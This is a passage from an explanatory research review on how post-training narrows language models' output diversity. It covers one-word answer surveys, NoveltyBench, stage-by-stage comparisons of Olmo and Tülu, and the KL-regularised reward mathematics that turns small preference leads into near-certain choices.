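| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.81 | 36% | 2.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.41 | 35% | 1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.30 | 30% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.20 | 30% | 1.6 |
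| Grok 4.7 | 1.20 | 27% | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 21% | 1.2 |

The scores run from 1.00 to 5.30 bits, with Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft, far above the rest. Nearly a third of its answers were ones that no other model gave. Parikh checked 22 of these and found 15 valid, such as "pectolite" for a mineral. Most of the other seven were in the wrong category, such as "barometer" for a type of weather. The most conventional models are mainstream assistants from the big labs.

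Unusual models come in two kinds. Some give widely varied answers, and most of their originality disappears when the temperature is set to zero. WizardLM-2 fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, which made it the most conventional model of all. Others repeat a single answer that differs from what other models usually give. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit in all eight tries. This second kind of difference benefits users who compare several chatbots, but not those who ask the same model again.

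### The same second choice

When models don't give the most common answer, they mostly give the same alternative. Tesla made up 95% of the inventors other than Edison, mustard 91% of the condiments other than ketchup, and mango 77% of the fruits other than apple. For an earlier version of the study, Parikh asked 44 models for "an unusual fruit", and even then most answers were durian (44%) or rambutan (34%).

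A menu with the two most common answers could therefore cover nearly all of the models' first answers while leaving out much of what people would say. A second chatbot often gives the same answer as the first, and when it doesn't, its answer is fairly predictable. Choosing one from another developer helps a little. Parikh compared the rare answers that models share and found that the closest match for 56 of 93 models was another model from the same family, compared with about 43 expected from the models' general tendencies.

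### Apples, oranges and undergraduates

People also say "oak" a lot. For a human baseline, Parikh used the 2004 *category norms* from Van Overschelde and colleagues, tables of the examples people give when a psychologist names a category. Twenty of their categories match the Census.

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the modal answer | 69% | 36% |
| Oak, among trees | 95% | 31% |
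| Orange, among fruits | 0.4% (3 of 828) | 14% |
| Tomato, among vegetables | 0.2% | 11% |
| Average number of answers above 5% | 2.8 | 4.8 |

The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories. One of the exceptions, occupations, was nearly a tie. The other was countries, where 66% of people named the United States, their own country. Models named it in only 2 of 820 answers, and the rest were spread over Japan, France, Canada and others. Tomato is a weak example because it is botanically a fruit, but that objection doesn't apply to orange.

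The two procedures differ in ways that affect the comparison. According to *Category Exemplar Production Norms for Hong Kong Cantonese*, the American participants listed examples against a time limit, and the "first response" figures give the share who started with each one. The models gave only one word. The comparison also counts each person once but each model eight times, which mixes a model's repetition of itself with its agreement with others. Parikh therefore repeated the comparison in the 14 categories with complete human data, counting only each model's most frequent answer. The gap remained, with the top answer accounting for 75% of models' answers and 34% of people's. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. Having far more people than models raises the human figure somewhat, but not nearly enough to explain a fourfold gap.

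The human answers come from US undergraduates and date from around 2004. At least 600 people responded to each category, according to *Category production norms for 117 concrete and abstract categories*. A broader group would probably have given more varied answers, so the comparison may understate how narrow the models are. It may also overstate it, because the 20 shared categories lean towards those with an obvious best example, where models are most repetitive.

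These figures can't establish that orange is a case of preference removal, though it looks like one. People listing fruits start with whatever comes to mind, which isn't necessarily the fruit they want to eat. And a model that never gives "orange" first may well include it in a list of ten.

### NoveltyBench

Recommendations, stories and jokes are closer to what people ask for than single nouns. NoveltyBench (Zhang et al., 2025) tests such requests with 100 prompts written for the benchmark and 1,000 from real ChatGPT conversations. Each of 20 models answered every prompt ten times at temperature 1. A classifier trained on 1,000 human-labelled pairs of answers then grouped answers that would be equivalent to a user. The classifier is only moderately accurate. The paper's main text reports 79% agreement with human labels on 100 new pairs, and its appendix reports 71%.

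The first score is the number of different answers in ten. The second, *utility*, also accounts for quality. It assumes that after each answer a user has a probability $p$ of asking for another, and that repeated answers are worthless to them:

$$\text{Utility} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{10} n_i\, u_i\, p^{\,i-1}}{\sum_{i=1}^{10} p^{\,i-1}}$$

The quality of answer $i$ is $u_i$, from 1 to 10, and $n_i$ is 1 if the answer is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. Zhang and colleagues set $p$ to 0.8. Ten different perfect answers then score 10, and one perfect answer given ten times scores 2.24.

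| Model | Different answers in ten | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.25 | 3.93 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.49 | 2.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.74 | 2.81 |
| GPT-4o | 3.88 | 3.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.65 | 3.11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.76 | 2.36 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's utility is barely above the score for one perfect answer repeated ten times. The benchmark's best-known finding is that larger models often gave fewer different answers than smaller ones from the same family, although Llama 3.1 405B gave more than the 70B model and GPT-4o gave more than GPT-4o mini. Llama 3.2 1B gave the largest number of different answers, but its utility was lower than the 8B model's because the answers were worse. Gemma 2 is a more convincing case, because its smallest model came first on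 both the number of different answers and utility.

Eight of the benchmark's creators answered the 100 hand-written prompts, and three leading models each answered them eight times. The people gave more varied answers, although they all worked or studied at the same institution. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers the paper prints.

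Results for newer models are scarce. As of August 2025, every entry on the NoveltyBench leaderboard dated from March of that year. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) gathers scores from several creativity tests but has no NoveltyBench score for Gemini 2.5 or for any Claude model from Sonnet 4 onwards. More recent work mostly uses the benchmark to test remedies. For example, *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture* (2026) reports that PRISM, which changes a model's context rather than its training, raised GPT-4o mini's number of different answers by 28%.

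### Are newer models narrower?

The Census gives a mixed answer. Lower scores in this table mean more conventional answers.

| Family | Early model | Later model | Recent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2.06 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 1.47 (GPT-5) | 1.24 (GPT-6.1 Sol) |
| Gemini | 2.11 (2.5 Pro) | 1.34 (3.1 Pro) | 1.20 (3.8 Flash) |
| Grok | 1.82 (4.20) | 1.17 (4.5) | 1.20 (4.7) |
| Qwen | 1.98 (2.5 72B) | 1.25 (3 235B) | 1.20 (3.8 2.4T) |
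| DeepSeek | 1.61 (V3-0324) | 3.23 (V3.2) | 1.81 (V4 Pro) |
| Claude | 2.29 (3 Haiku) | 1.00 (Opus 4.5) | 1.98 (Sonnet 5.5) |

The Census shows trends in particular model families but no general trend. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen became more conventional. Claude did too until its fifth generation, when some models moved away from the common answers and others, such as Opus 5.5 at 1.35 bits, stayed fairly close to them. Across all 58 models in these families, the correlation between release order and surprisal is −0.27, a weak decline. It shrinks to −0.12 when Parikh compares small models only with small ones and flagships only with flagships, and a correlation that size could easily be chance.

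DeepSeek V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, but V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, and V3.2 did so in only 7. Something DeepSeek did after training the base model made the answers more varied, although Parikh found that supervised fine-tuning made them less varied in three open model families.

A second study, *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026), found that models are becoming more alike. The researchers collected answers from 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. The models suggested original uses for ten everyday objects, such as a shoe or a hammer, and responded to the 100 open-ended queries from *Artificial Hivemind*. The researchers divided the release dates into nine periods and measured the embedding distance between answers from different providers' models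 within each period.

For the everyday objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last. For the open-ended queries, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Both declines appeared in all 1,000 repetitions of the analysis, each of which picked a different random model to represent each provider in each period, so a few unusual models probably didn't produce the result. The analysis used only ten objects, though, and the result may not hold for others.

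Patel and colleagues also embedded each model's whole list of uses as a single text, so a shared list format could lower the distance even if the ideas didn't change. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same weakness in the original Hivemind scores. I trust the large decline for everyday objects more than the decline for open-ended queries. Neither decline supports the paper's suggestion that models are becoming less creative, because two models can have the same good ideas.

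The third study, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite trend in a different kind of answer. It measured the variety of factual claims in 27 models' writing on 155 topics, such as democracy and the Berlin Wall. Each model responded to 200 differently worded requests per topic. Another model broke the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and a program grouped the claims that implied each other. The researchers then reduced the samples so that each was about equally complete, and calculated the effective number of different claims for each model and topic.

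That number rose over successive versions of Llama, Gemma and OpenAI's models, but not of Qwen. Gemma 3 and GPT-5 made the largest gains. GPT-5 had the highest average, 2,621, but this was below the 3,110 for up to 40 pages from a Google search on the topic's name. Wright and colleagues consider that search a low bar, since a person could search in more than one way. Letting a model read search results before it answered raised the number considerably. As on NoveltyBench, larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones.

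More claims don't always mean more knowledge, because the method doesn't check whether claims are true. Invented facts count as much as real ones, which may inflate the counts for small models in particular. The claims also don't represent all kinds of knowledge equally. For topics tied to particular countries, the researchers matched the models' claims to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more in five of the eight countries, and didn't reflect the local ones more in any. The newest model in the study is GPT-5, from 2025, so it is unknown whether the rise has continued in 2026.

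### Why the trends disagree

| | What it compares | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Parikh | One-word answers with those of all other models | Depends on the family |
| Patel and colleagues | Answers from different providers' models in the same period | More alike |
| Wright and colleagues | Claims across one model's many answers | More varied |

All three results could be correct. Suppose that in 2023 one model always suggests pizza for dinner and another always suggests dal. By 2026, both choose evenly among the same ten dishes. Each model's range has grown from one dish to ten, but if each model is asked once, their two suggestions now differ 90% of the time instead of always. Patel and colleagues, who collected one answer per model and prompt, would record a decline in diversity, while a study that collects many answers from each model would record a tenfold increase.

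Answer length also matters. An essay on the Berlin Wall has room for dozens of obscure facts as well as the obvious ones, so a model that knows more can score higher without changing what it mentions first. A one-word answer has room only for the model's first choice. A model can therefore become more predictable when asked to name a fruit while writing more informative essays about history.

The wording of the requests affects the results in the same direction. Wright and colleagues pooled answers to 200 different requests about each topic, including requests for essays, whereas Parikh repeated identical requests. A model that responds more closely to the details of a request will look more varied in Wright's design, but the change won't show up in Parikh's. Repeating the request is the more realistic test for someone who types "dinner ideas" every evening.

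Finally, the studies cover different models. Wright and colleagues included no Claude, Gemini or Grok models, and their OpenAI models stop at GPT-5, while Patel and colleagues saw the decline on open-ended queries mainly from 2025 onwards. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from differences in the years and companies covered. Running all three measures on the same models and prompts, with many answers from each model, would show how much of it does.

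## Does post-training narrow outputs, and at which stage?

Post-training narrows the outputs of most models that researchers have followed from the base model onwards. The largest drop usually comes at supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the first stage, although part of that drop comes from the model learning to answer the question at all. Preference tuning further reduces variety by a lot in some models and hardly at all in others. The evidence comes from open models whose developers released a version after each stage. Comparing finished chatbots can't isolate the effect of each stage, because they also differ in size, data and developer.

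For years, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was the main suspected cause of narrowing. The earliest account that Parikh cites is *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer Janus. Janus described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 kept giving nearly the same answer to questions that its base model answered in many ways, and attributed this to RLHF. But OpenAI had trained that model with supervised fine-tuning, on examples written by people and on model answers that people had rated highly, rather than with RLHF. A second post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), argued that RLHF narrowed outputs no more than other fine-tuning did.

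Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) then tested RLHF directly in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* and found that it made summaries less varied, both for a single text and across different texts. As Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, the same study found no meaningful loss of variety in following general instructions. RLHF could therefore narrow outputs, but it was unclear how much variety had been lost before RLHF began. Later studies measured each stage separately and found that the training data can matter as much as the method.

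### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compares 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, all descended from one base model. Three "Think" versions, saved after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, reason at length before they answer. Three "Instruct" versions, saved at the same points, answer directly. Six "RL-Zero" versions were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

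Each version produced 16 outputs for every prompt in 15 tasks, which included summarising news, solving mathematics problems, writing stories and discussing contested values. The researchers removed the written reasoning and measured the average embedding distance between the final answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a share of the base model's diversity.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
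|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | (skipped) | (skipped) | −7% | 93% |

Instruct and Think started SFT from different models, so the table doesn't show that SFT harmed Instruct less. Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT model, which had already lost 62% of its diversity. This second round of SFT restored some of that loss, raising diversity from 38% of the base model's level to 62%.

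The two rounds used different data. Think learned from about 2.3 million answers written by two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's 2.2 million examples came from a wider mix of sources, including several GPT models. The researchers think this breadth probably explains the recovery, but they acknowledge that retraining an already narrowed model may also have an effect. None of the 13 versions was made by training the base model directly on the Instruct data, which would be needed to separate the two explanations.

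DPO removed far more diversity from Instruct than from Think. The researchers attribute this to Think having little left to lose, but that can't fully explain the difference, because DPO also removed a larger share of Instruct's remaining diversity (37%) than of Think's (11%). The two lines also used different preference data, and Instruct's included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model.

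Reinforcement learning slightly increased the diversity of Think's answers on most tasks, but on a set of school mathematics problems it reduced Instruct's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. RL-Zero models rewarded for following format instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, while those rewarded for working code kept 88%. These figures are high partly because RL-Zero training changed some behaviour very little. Judges preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97% of the time for Think's and Instruct's stories.

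Losses also differ widely among the 15 tasks, which the averages don't show. Think lost 78% of its diversity on PRISM, a set of conversations about values people disagree on. For a request such as "What should I consider before having children?", this loss matters more than a loss of variety in arithmetic.

Wording often became more varied while meaning narrowed. In Think's stories, a length-corrected count of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Anyone who measured only wording would conclude that post-training made the stories more diverse.

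The researchers also tested whether the written reasoning caused the loss of diversity. They made the Olmo Think models skip it by inserting an empty block where the reasoning would go, and diversity stayed about the same on nearly every task. In the One-Word Census, 22 of 25 models gave less conventional answers with reasoning turned off. The two results may not conflict, because the tests differed in two ways. The Census models had a built-in switch for turning reasoning off, while Olmo had never been trained on empty reasoning. The Census comparison also measured how far a model's answers departed from other models' answers, which can change even when the variety of the model's own answers doesn't.

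### One-word answers at every stage

Parikh ran each of the Census's 96 requests 20 times on three open models at each stage of training. Surprisal is higher when other models rarely give the same answers. The last column gives the average entropy of each version's answers, converted to an effective number of answers.

| Model | Stage | Surprisal (bits) | Share on the most common answer | Effective number of answers |
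|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Base | 5.88 | 23% | 9.1 |
| | SFT | 2.44 | 54% | 2.5 |
| | DPO | 2.18 | 58% | 2.2 |
| | RL | 2.15 | 57% | 2.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Base | 5.82 | 25% | 8.2 |
| | SFT | 3.74 | 37% | 3.7 |
| | DPO | 3.36 | 43% | 2.8 |
| | RL | 3.26 | 42% | 2.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Base | 8.69 | 5% | 15.1 |
| | SFT | 5.62 | 22% | 7.6 |
| | DPO | 5.75 | 19% | 7.4 |
| | RL | 5.92 | 18% | 8.0 |

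SFT narrows outputs the most in all three models, but later stages can also have a noticeable effect. In the 7B model, DPO reduced the effective number of answers left after SFT by nearly a quarter. In Tülu, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 3.1, the stages after SFT moved the answers slightly away from the common ones.

The base models' scores overstate their variety, because base models often continue a request instead of answering it. The program still extracts a word from whatever they write, and that word looks like a very unusual choice of tree. Tülu's base model matched the most common answer only 5% of the time, probably largely because it often didn't answer.

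To get around this, Parikh read the base models' probabilities directly. For each category, he took the six or so answers that finished models give most often and calculated how likely the base model was to give each one in reply to the question. The base models already ranked the finished models' most common answer first in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68% both before and after SFT, but SFT raised the most common answer's share of the probability among the candidates from 44% to 58%.

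So the base model often has the same most common answer as the finished model but gives it less often. Suppose a base model suggests pizza 30% of the time and divides the rest among nine other dishes, and fine-tuning raises pizza to 90%. Pizza is the most common suggestion both before and after, but the other dishes' combined share falls from 70% to 10%. The calculation also covers only answers that finished models tend to give, so it can't show how much probability the base model gave to other answers, such as an orange when asked for a fruit.

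OLMo 3.1 32B seems to have picked up at least one favourite word, "serendipity", during SFT. When asked to pick a word, the base model never gave that answer in 199 attempts, which means the word's probability was at most about 1.5%. After SFT it was the most common answer, at 14%. DPO then reduced it to 7% and reinforcement learning to 2%. Parikh found the word in only 395 of 2.15 million SFT examples, but in the examples that teach the model to use software tools, an invented random-word generator returned it more often than any other word. He treats this as a correlation, since nobody has retrained the model without those examples.

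### Did the base model already have a favourite?

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that models develop preferences for certain answers before post-training, and that SFT only reveals and strengthens them. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, then had it write 100 metaphors about each of five topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. For four of the five, the model clearly preferred one image, such as a river for time and a photograph for nostalgia. The training data contained no metaphors about these topics, so the preferences must have come from the base model.

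They then added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When the added metaphor used the image the model already used most, that image's share rose from 39% to 69% on average. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1–12% of the model's new metaphors. When it compared the topic to food ("Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon"), the model never adopted the comparison.

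Fortier and colleagues' conclusion that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it is too strong. In a further experiment, the model learned the sandwich metaphor from only five to seven copies, less than 1% of a very small training set. A developer's SFT data contains millions of examples, often from a few teacher models with repetitive outputs, so a phrase can easily appear far more than seven times.

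Their other test used base models with no fine-tuning. Given only "Here is a metaphor about time", Llama's base model used varied images, including a rubber band and a worm. When text beginning "Sure! Happy to help" came before that prompt, 87% of Llama's metaphors used a river, and the base versions of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 used a thief 85% and 76% of the time. Well-known examples in the prompt had a similar effect. After three well-known metaphors, 99% of Llama's completions used a river or a thief. Only 29% did after three less familiar ones, and the rest used 26 other images.

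A base model can therefore produce either a narrow or a wide range of outputs, depending on the preceding text. SFT seems to make the narrow range permanent. Recent base models may also have picked up some of this behaviour from chatbots, because their training text contains assistant-style examples. Fortier and colleagues suggest this as a reason Qwen3 needed less prompting than the other models to converge.

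In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) measured how much the wording of a request affects a model's outputs at each stage. They tested OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 on 15 random choices, such as a digit, a dice roll or a prime number below 50. Each task had 100 lead-ins, from formal ("According to my calculations, the number is") to playful, and they collected 2,000 valid answers for each.

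The base models' answers varied greatly with the lead-in. One wording produced a clear preference for 7, and another for 1. After SFT, the preferences were nearly the same whatever the wording, and they closely matched the base model's preferences under one of the lead-ins. DPO and reinforcement learning then made the already favored answers more likely. Their probability ended up about 43% higher than in the base model for OLMo 2, and 28% higher for Tülu 3.

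The match with the base model is weaker evidence than it seems, because Samanta and colleagues picked the closest of 100 patterns after seeing the result, so some resemblance was bound to turn up. They also found no reliable match for colours, metaphors and other open-ended choices, which are the tasks most like a menu. The finding that SFT makes models less sensitive to wording doesn't depend on that match. This lower sensitivity makes rewording less effective, and rewording is one of the few ways a user can still get a different answer from a model with a fixed temperature.

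### How much does preference tuning add?

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, blames DPO instead. He asked each version of Zephyr, a chatbot built on the Mistral 7B base model, 200 questions about common misconceptions, ten times each. A program grouped answers that shared enough pairs of adjacent letters. Liu's main measure, the share of questions whose ten answers all fell into one group, was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO.

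Out of 200 questions, those percentages amount to zero, three and eight, so the evidence against DPO consists of five additional questions. But the average number of groups fell by about the same amount at each stage, from 9.28 to 8.63 at SFT and then to 8.01 at DPO. The single-group rate rises when a question's answers go from two groups to one, but not when they go from ten to two.

Liu used the same questions and grouping for Tülu 3 as for Zephyr but got a different result, so the difference must come from the models or their training. Tülu fell from 9.46 groups to 9.02 after SFT, then rose to 9.31 after DPO and reinforcement learning, statistically indistinguishable from the base model. Zephyr's DPO used 60,000 pairs from one dataset, while Tülu's used a curated mixture from several areas and corrected for judges' tendency to favour longer answers. Liu tested only one model of each kind,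 so it isn't clear which of these differences mattered.

For Tülu itself, three studies tested the same 8-billion-parameter family and still disagree about what happened after SFT. (Fortier and colleagues used its 3.1 update.)

| Study | Requests | Measure | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortier and colleagues | Open-ended | Average similarity (higher is narrower) | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
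| Parikh | One-word answers | Effective number (lower is narrower) | 7.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Liu | Factual questions | Groups in ten answers (lower is narrower) | 9.02 | (not tested) | 9.31 |

Only the first row shows clear narrowing after SFT. Fortier and colleagues collected 50 answers to each of the 100 open-ended queries from *Artificial Hivemind*. They describe the increases in similarity after SFT as modest, which is fair for Olmo 3, whose 7B model rose from 0.790 to 0.822 at DPO. For both sizes of Tülu, however, DPO removed about a third of the dissimilarity remaining after SFT.

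The difference between Fortier's and Liu's results is more likely to come from the requests than from one measure capturing meaning and the other only wording, because Fortier's own measures of wording also show Tülu becoming more repetitive at DPO. An open-ended answer could run to 2,048 tokens, which leaves plenty of room for shared openings, structure and formatting, and Fortier and colleagues noticed more formatting, such as bold type, in the later versions. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers with different ideas can still score as highly similar, so some of Tülu's jump may reflect a more uniform style. The jump disappears with one-word answers, which have no room for style.

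Fortier and colleagues also can't establish that SFT is the main cause, because they didn't score base models on the open-ended queries. Their figures show that answers were already similar after SFT, but not how much SFT had contributed to that similarity. The best evidence for a large drop in diversity during SFT comes from the 13 versions of Olmo and from the Census.

In *One Fish, Two Fish, but Not the Whole Sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) used language models to simulate groups of people and compared them with human data, including the colours people associate with words. They measured how much the simulated individuals differed from each other relative to how much each one's own responses varied. Preference-tuned models were also generally less diverse here than counterparts with only instruction tuning. No model was as diverse as people, even without preference tuning.

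SFT accounts for most of the measured loss of diversity in the Olmo models and in the Census. The effect of preference tuning ranges from roughly none in some tests of Tülu to a loss of more than a third of the remaining diversity in Olmo 3 Instruct. Outside researchers can't run these comparisons on Claude, GPT or Gemini because the developers don't release the intermediate versions.

### Fine-tuning that restores variety

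If SFT narrowed outputs by its nature, more of it would make matters worse. Skobelev and colleagues show that it can do the opposite when the examples reflect the variety of real people's answers. They measure the *collision probability* $C$, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical, which is one divided by the inverse Simpson index. They then compare the model with people:

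$$R = \frac{C(\text{model})}{C(\text{people})}$$

The model is too narrow if the ratio $R$ is above 1 and too varied if it is below 1. In the dinner example, the probability that two randomly chosen people want the same dish most is 0.12. If a model named one dish at a time, choosing evenly among Model B's four, the probability that two of its answers matched would be 0.25. The ratio would be 0.25/0.12, or about 2.1, so the model would offer about half as many effective choices as people want.

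Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small Gemma and Qwen models on individual people's answers to three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough examples, all four came close to 1, the human level, on every survey. They repeated the experiment with people's solutions to programming problems, using a measure of how similar two programs are in structure. The models' ratios initially ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning moved them towards 1 whether they started above or below it.

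They also prove that the gap must close if the model learns the human distribution well enough. Let $p$ be the distribution of people's answers and $q$ the model's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much worse the model predicts people's answers than the true distribution would, and

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

The guarantee is weak when people's answers are varied. Even with a KL divergence of only 0.01, the collision probability could differ by up to 0.1. In the dinner example, it could rise from 0.12 to 0.22, which would cut the effective number of dishes from 8.3 to 4.5. A ratio of 1 also doesn't show that the model's answers match people's, since a model that swapped the shares of pizza and mole would still score exactly 1.

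The result fits the recovery of Olmo 3 Instruct. Ordinary SFT teaches a model one good answer to each request, often from a single teacher, whereas these experiments trained it on many people's answers to the same question, in realistic proportions. The survey models gave varied answers because their training data was varied. The method suits questions that have large samples of human answers, which most requests for ideas lack.

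An earlier study from the same team as the Olmo comparison shows the reverse effect. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B on one kind of material and tested them on another, for example training on Reddit posts and testing on news articles. They compared SFT and five preference-tuning methods, and tried several ways of adapting the models to the new material.

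The most effective adaptation strategy was to have a larger model write answers for the new material and treat them as better than the original human-written ones. A judge preferred the fine-tuned Llama's news summaries to the human references 36% of the time when Llama was trained on Reddit data alone, and 83% of the time when the larger model's summaries were used as training examples. The choice of adaptation strategy often mattered more for performance than the choice of preference-tuning method. But the study also found that using the larger model's answers caused mode collapse. As with Olmo 3 Think, a narrow source of model-written examples produced better answers with less variety.

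### When asking for the alternative stops working

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether narrowing a model's usual answers also damages its ability to give different ones when asked. For example, a model that usually suggests meat dishes can still serve a vegetarian well if it switches on request. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposing values, such as putting personal choice first or putting the group's interests first.

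For each of six such pairs of values, they trained two copies of a model, one to favour each value, and tested both on new questions. They ran SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. At each point in training, they asked questions both neutrally and with an instruction to answer according to one of the two values.

Under SFT, the models soon chose the favoured side on almost every neutral question. At first they followed instructions to take the other side well, but with more training they stopped. DPO and RLHF had the same two effects, and these effects were stronger when the training allowed the model to move further from its starting point. The damage spread to topics left out of the training, such as family and work. The models kept the ability to switch sides for longer when they answered in their own words instead of choosing between two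 options, but it still declined.

Dierking and colleagues tested whether models could identify which answer matched the requested value. Most failures to switch occurred when the model also failed to identify the matching answer, and a model that couldn't identify it rarely followed the instruction to switch. They then gave the fully trained Llama models brief SFT on the identification task. Both identification and switching rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models largely kept their usual preference on neutral questions. This doesn't establish that the loss of recognition caused the loss of switching. The two tasks also had similar wording, so some of the improvement may have carried over between prompts without any deeper recovery.

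The experiment shows that a narrow default and an inability to switch away from it are separate problems. If a model only has a narrow default, a vegetarian can get a suitable menu by mentioning their diet, but a model that has lost the ability to switch will fill the menu with meat even after they mention it. The experiment doesn't show that commercial chatbots have lost this ability, because its training was deliberately one-sided and developers normally train on many kinds of data at once.

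## Why would preference tuning drop options that fewer people want?

Preference tuning can almost eliminate an option that 40% of people prefer. The training objective turns a small lead in popularity into a large lead in probability, and common settings make this effect strong. Annotators may add to it by favouring familiar text, and supervised fine-tuning may teach the model to copy a narrow set of examples before preference tuning begins. These explanations can all be true at once, and experiments that change the training give some idea of how much each contributes.

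### The reward and the penalty

RLHF trains a model to score well with a reward model while staying close to the model it started from. Reward models make mistakes, and a model that was free to chase a high score would soon produce odd text. The objective is therefore a reward minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \; - \; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $y$ is a possible answer, $\pi_0(y)$ is its probability under the starting model, $\pi(y)$ is its probability under the tuned model, and $r(y)$ is its reward. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence, which grows as the tuned probabilities move away from the starting ones, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. Papers often call the starting model the base model, but it has usually been through SFT.

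The tuned probabilities have to add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution line by line, adding a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for this constraint and setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Rearranging gives $\ln \pi(y) = \ln \pi_0(y) + r(y)/\beta + c$, where $c$ is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials,

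$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. So an answer's tuned probability is its starting probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. DPO has the same optimum.

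Annotators supply comparisons, and the *Bradley–Terry* model turns these into rewards. It assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

Suppose the starting model suggests pizza and dal equally often, and 60% of annotators prefer pizza. The reward gap is then $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$, and the tuned model's odds of pizza over dal are $e^{0.405/\beta}$, or $1.5^{1/\beta}$.

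| $\beta$ | Pizza | How often dal appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 2 answers in 5 |
| 0.5 | 69.2% | 3 in 10 |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 1 in 59 |
| 0.01 | nearly 100% | 1 in 400 quadrillion |

The formula never gives dal a probability of zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every option the starting model could produce keeps some probability at the optimum. But when $\beta$ is 0.01, dal's probability is too small to be of much use to a person who likes it.

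### Forty per cent of the vote

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, read this result through social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. If a share $p$ of people prefer an answer to its only rival, they show that

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$ and equal starting probabilities, each answer appears as often as people prefer it. But $\beta$ is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the ratio between preferences to a power between 10 and 100, so an answer preferred by a clear majority appears almost every time. If 80% of people prefer one answer and $\beta$ is 0.1, the other appears about once in a million times.

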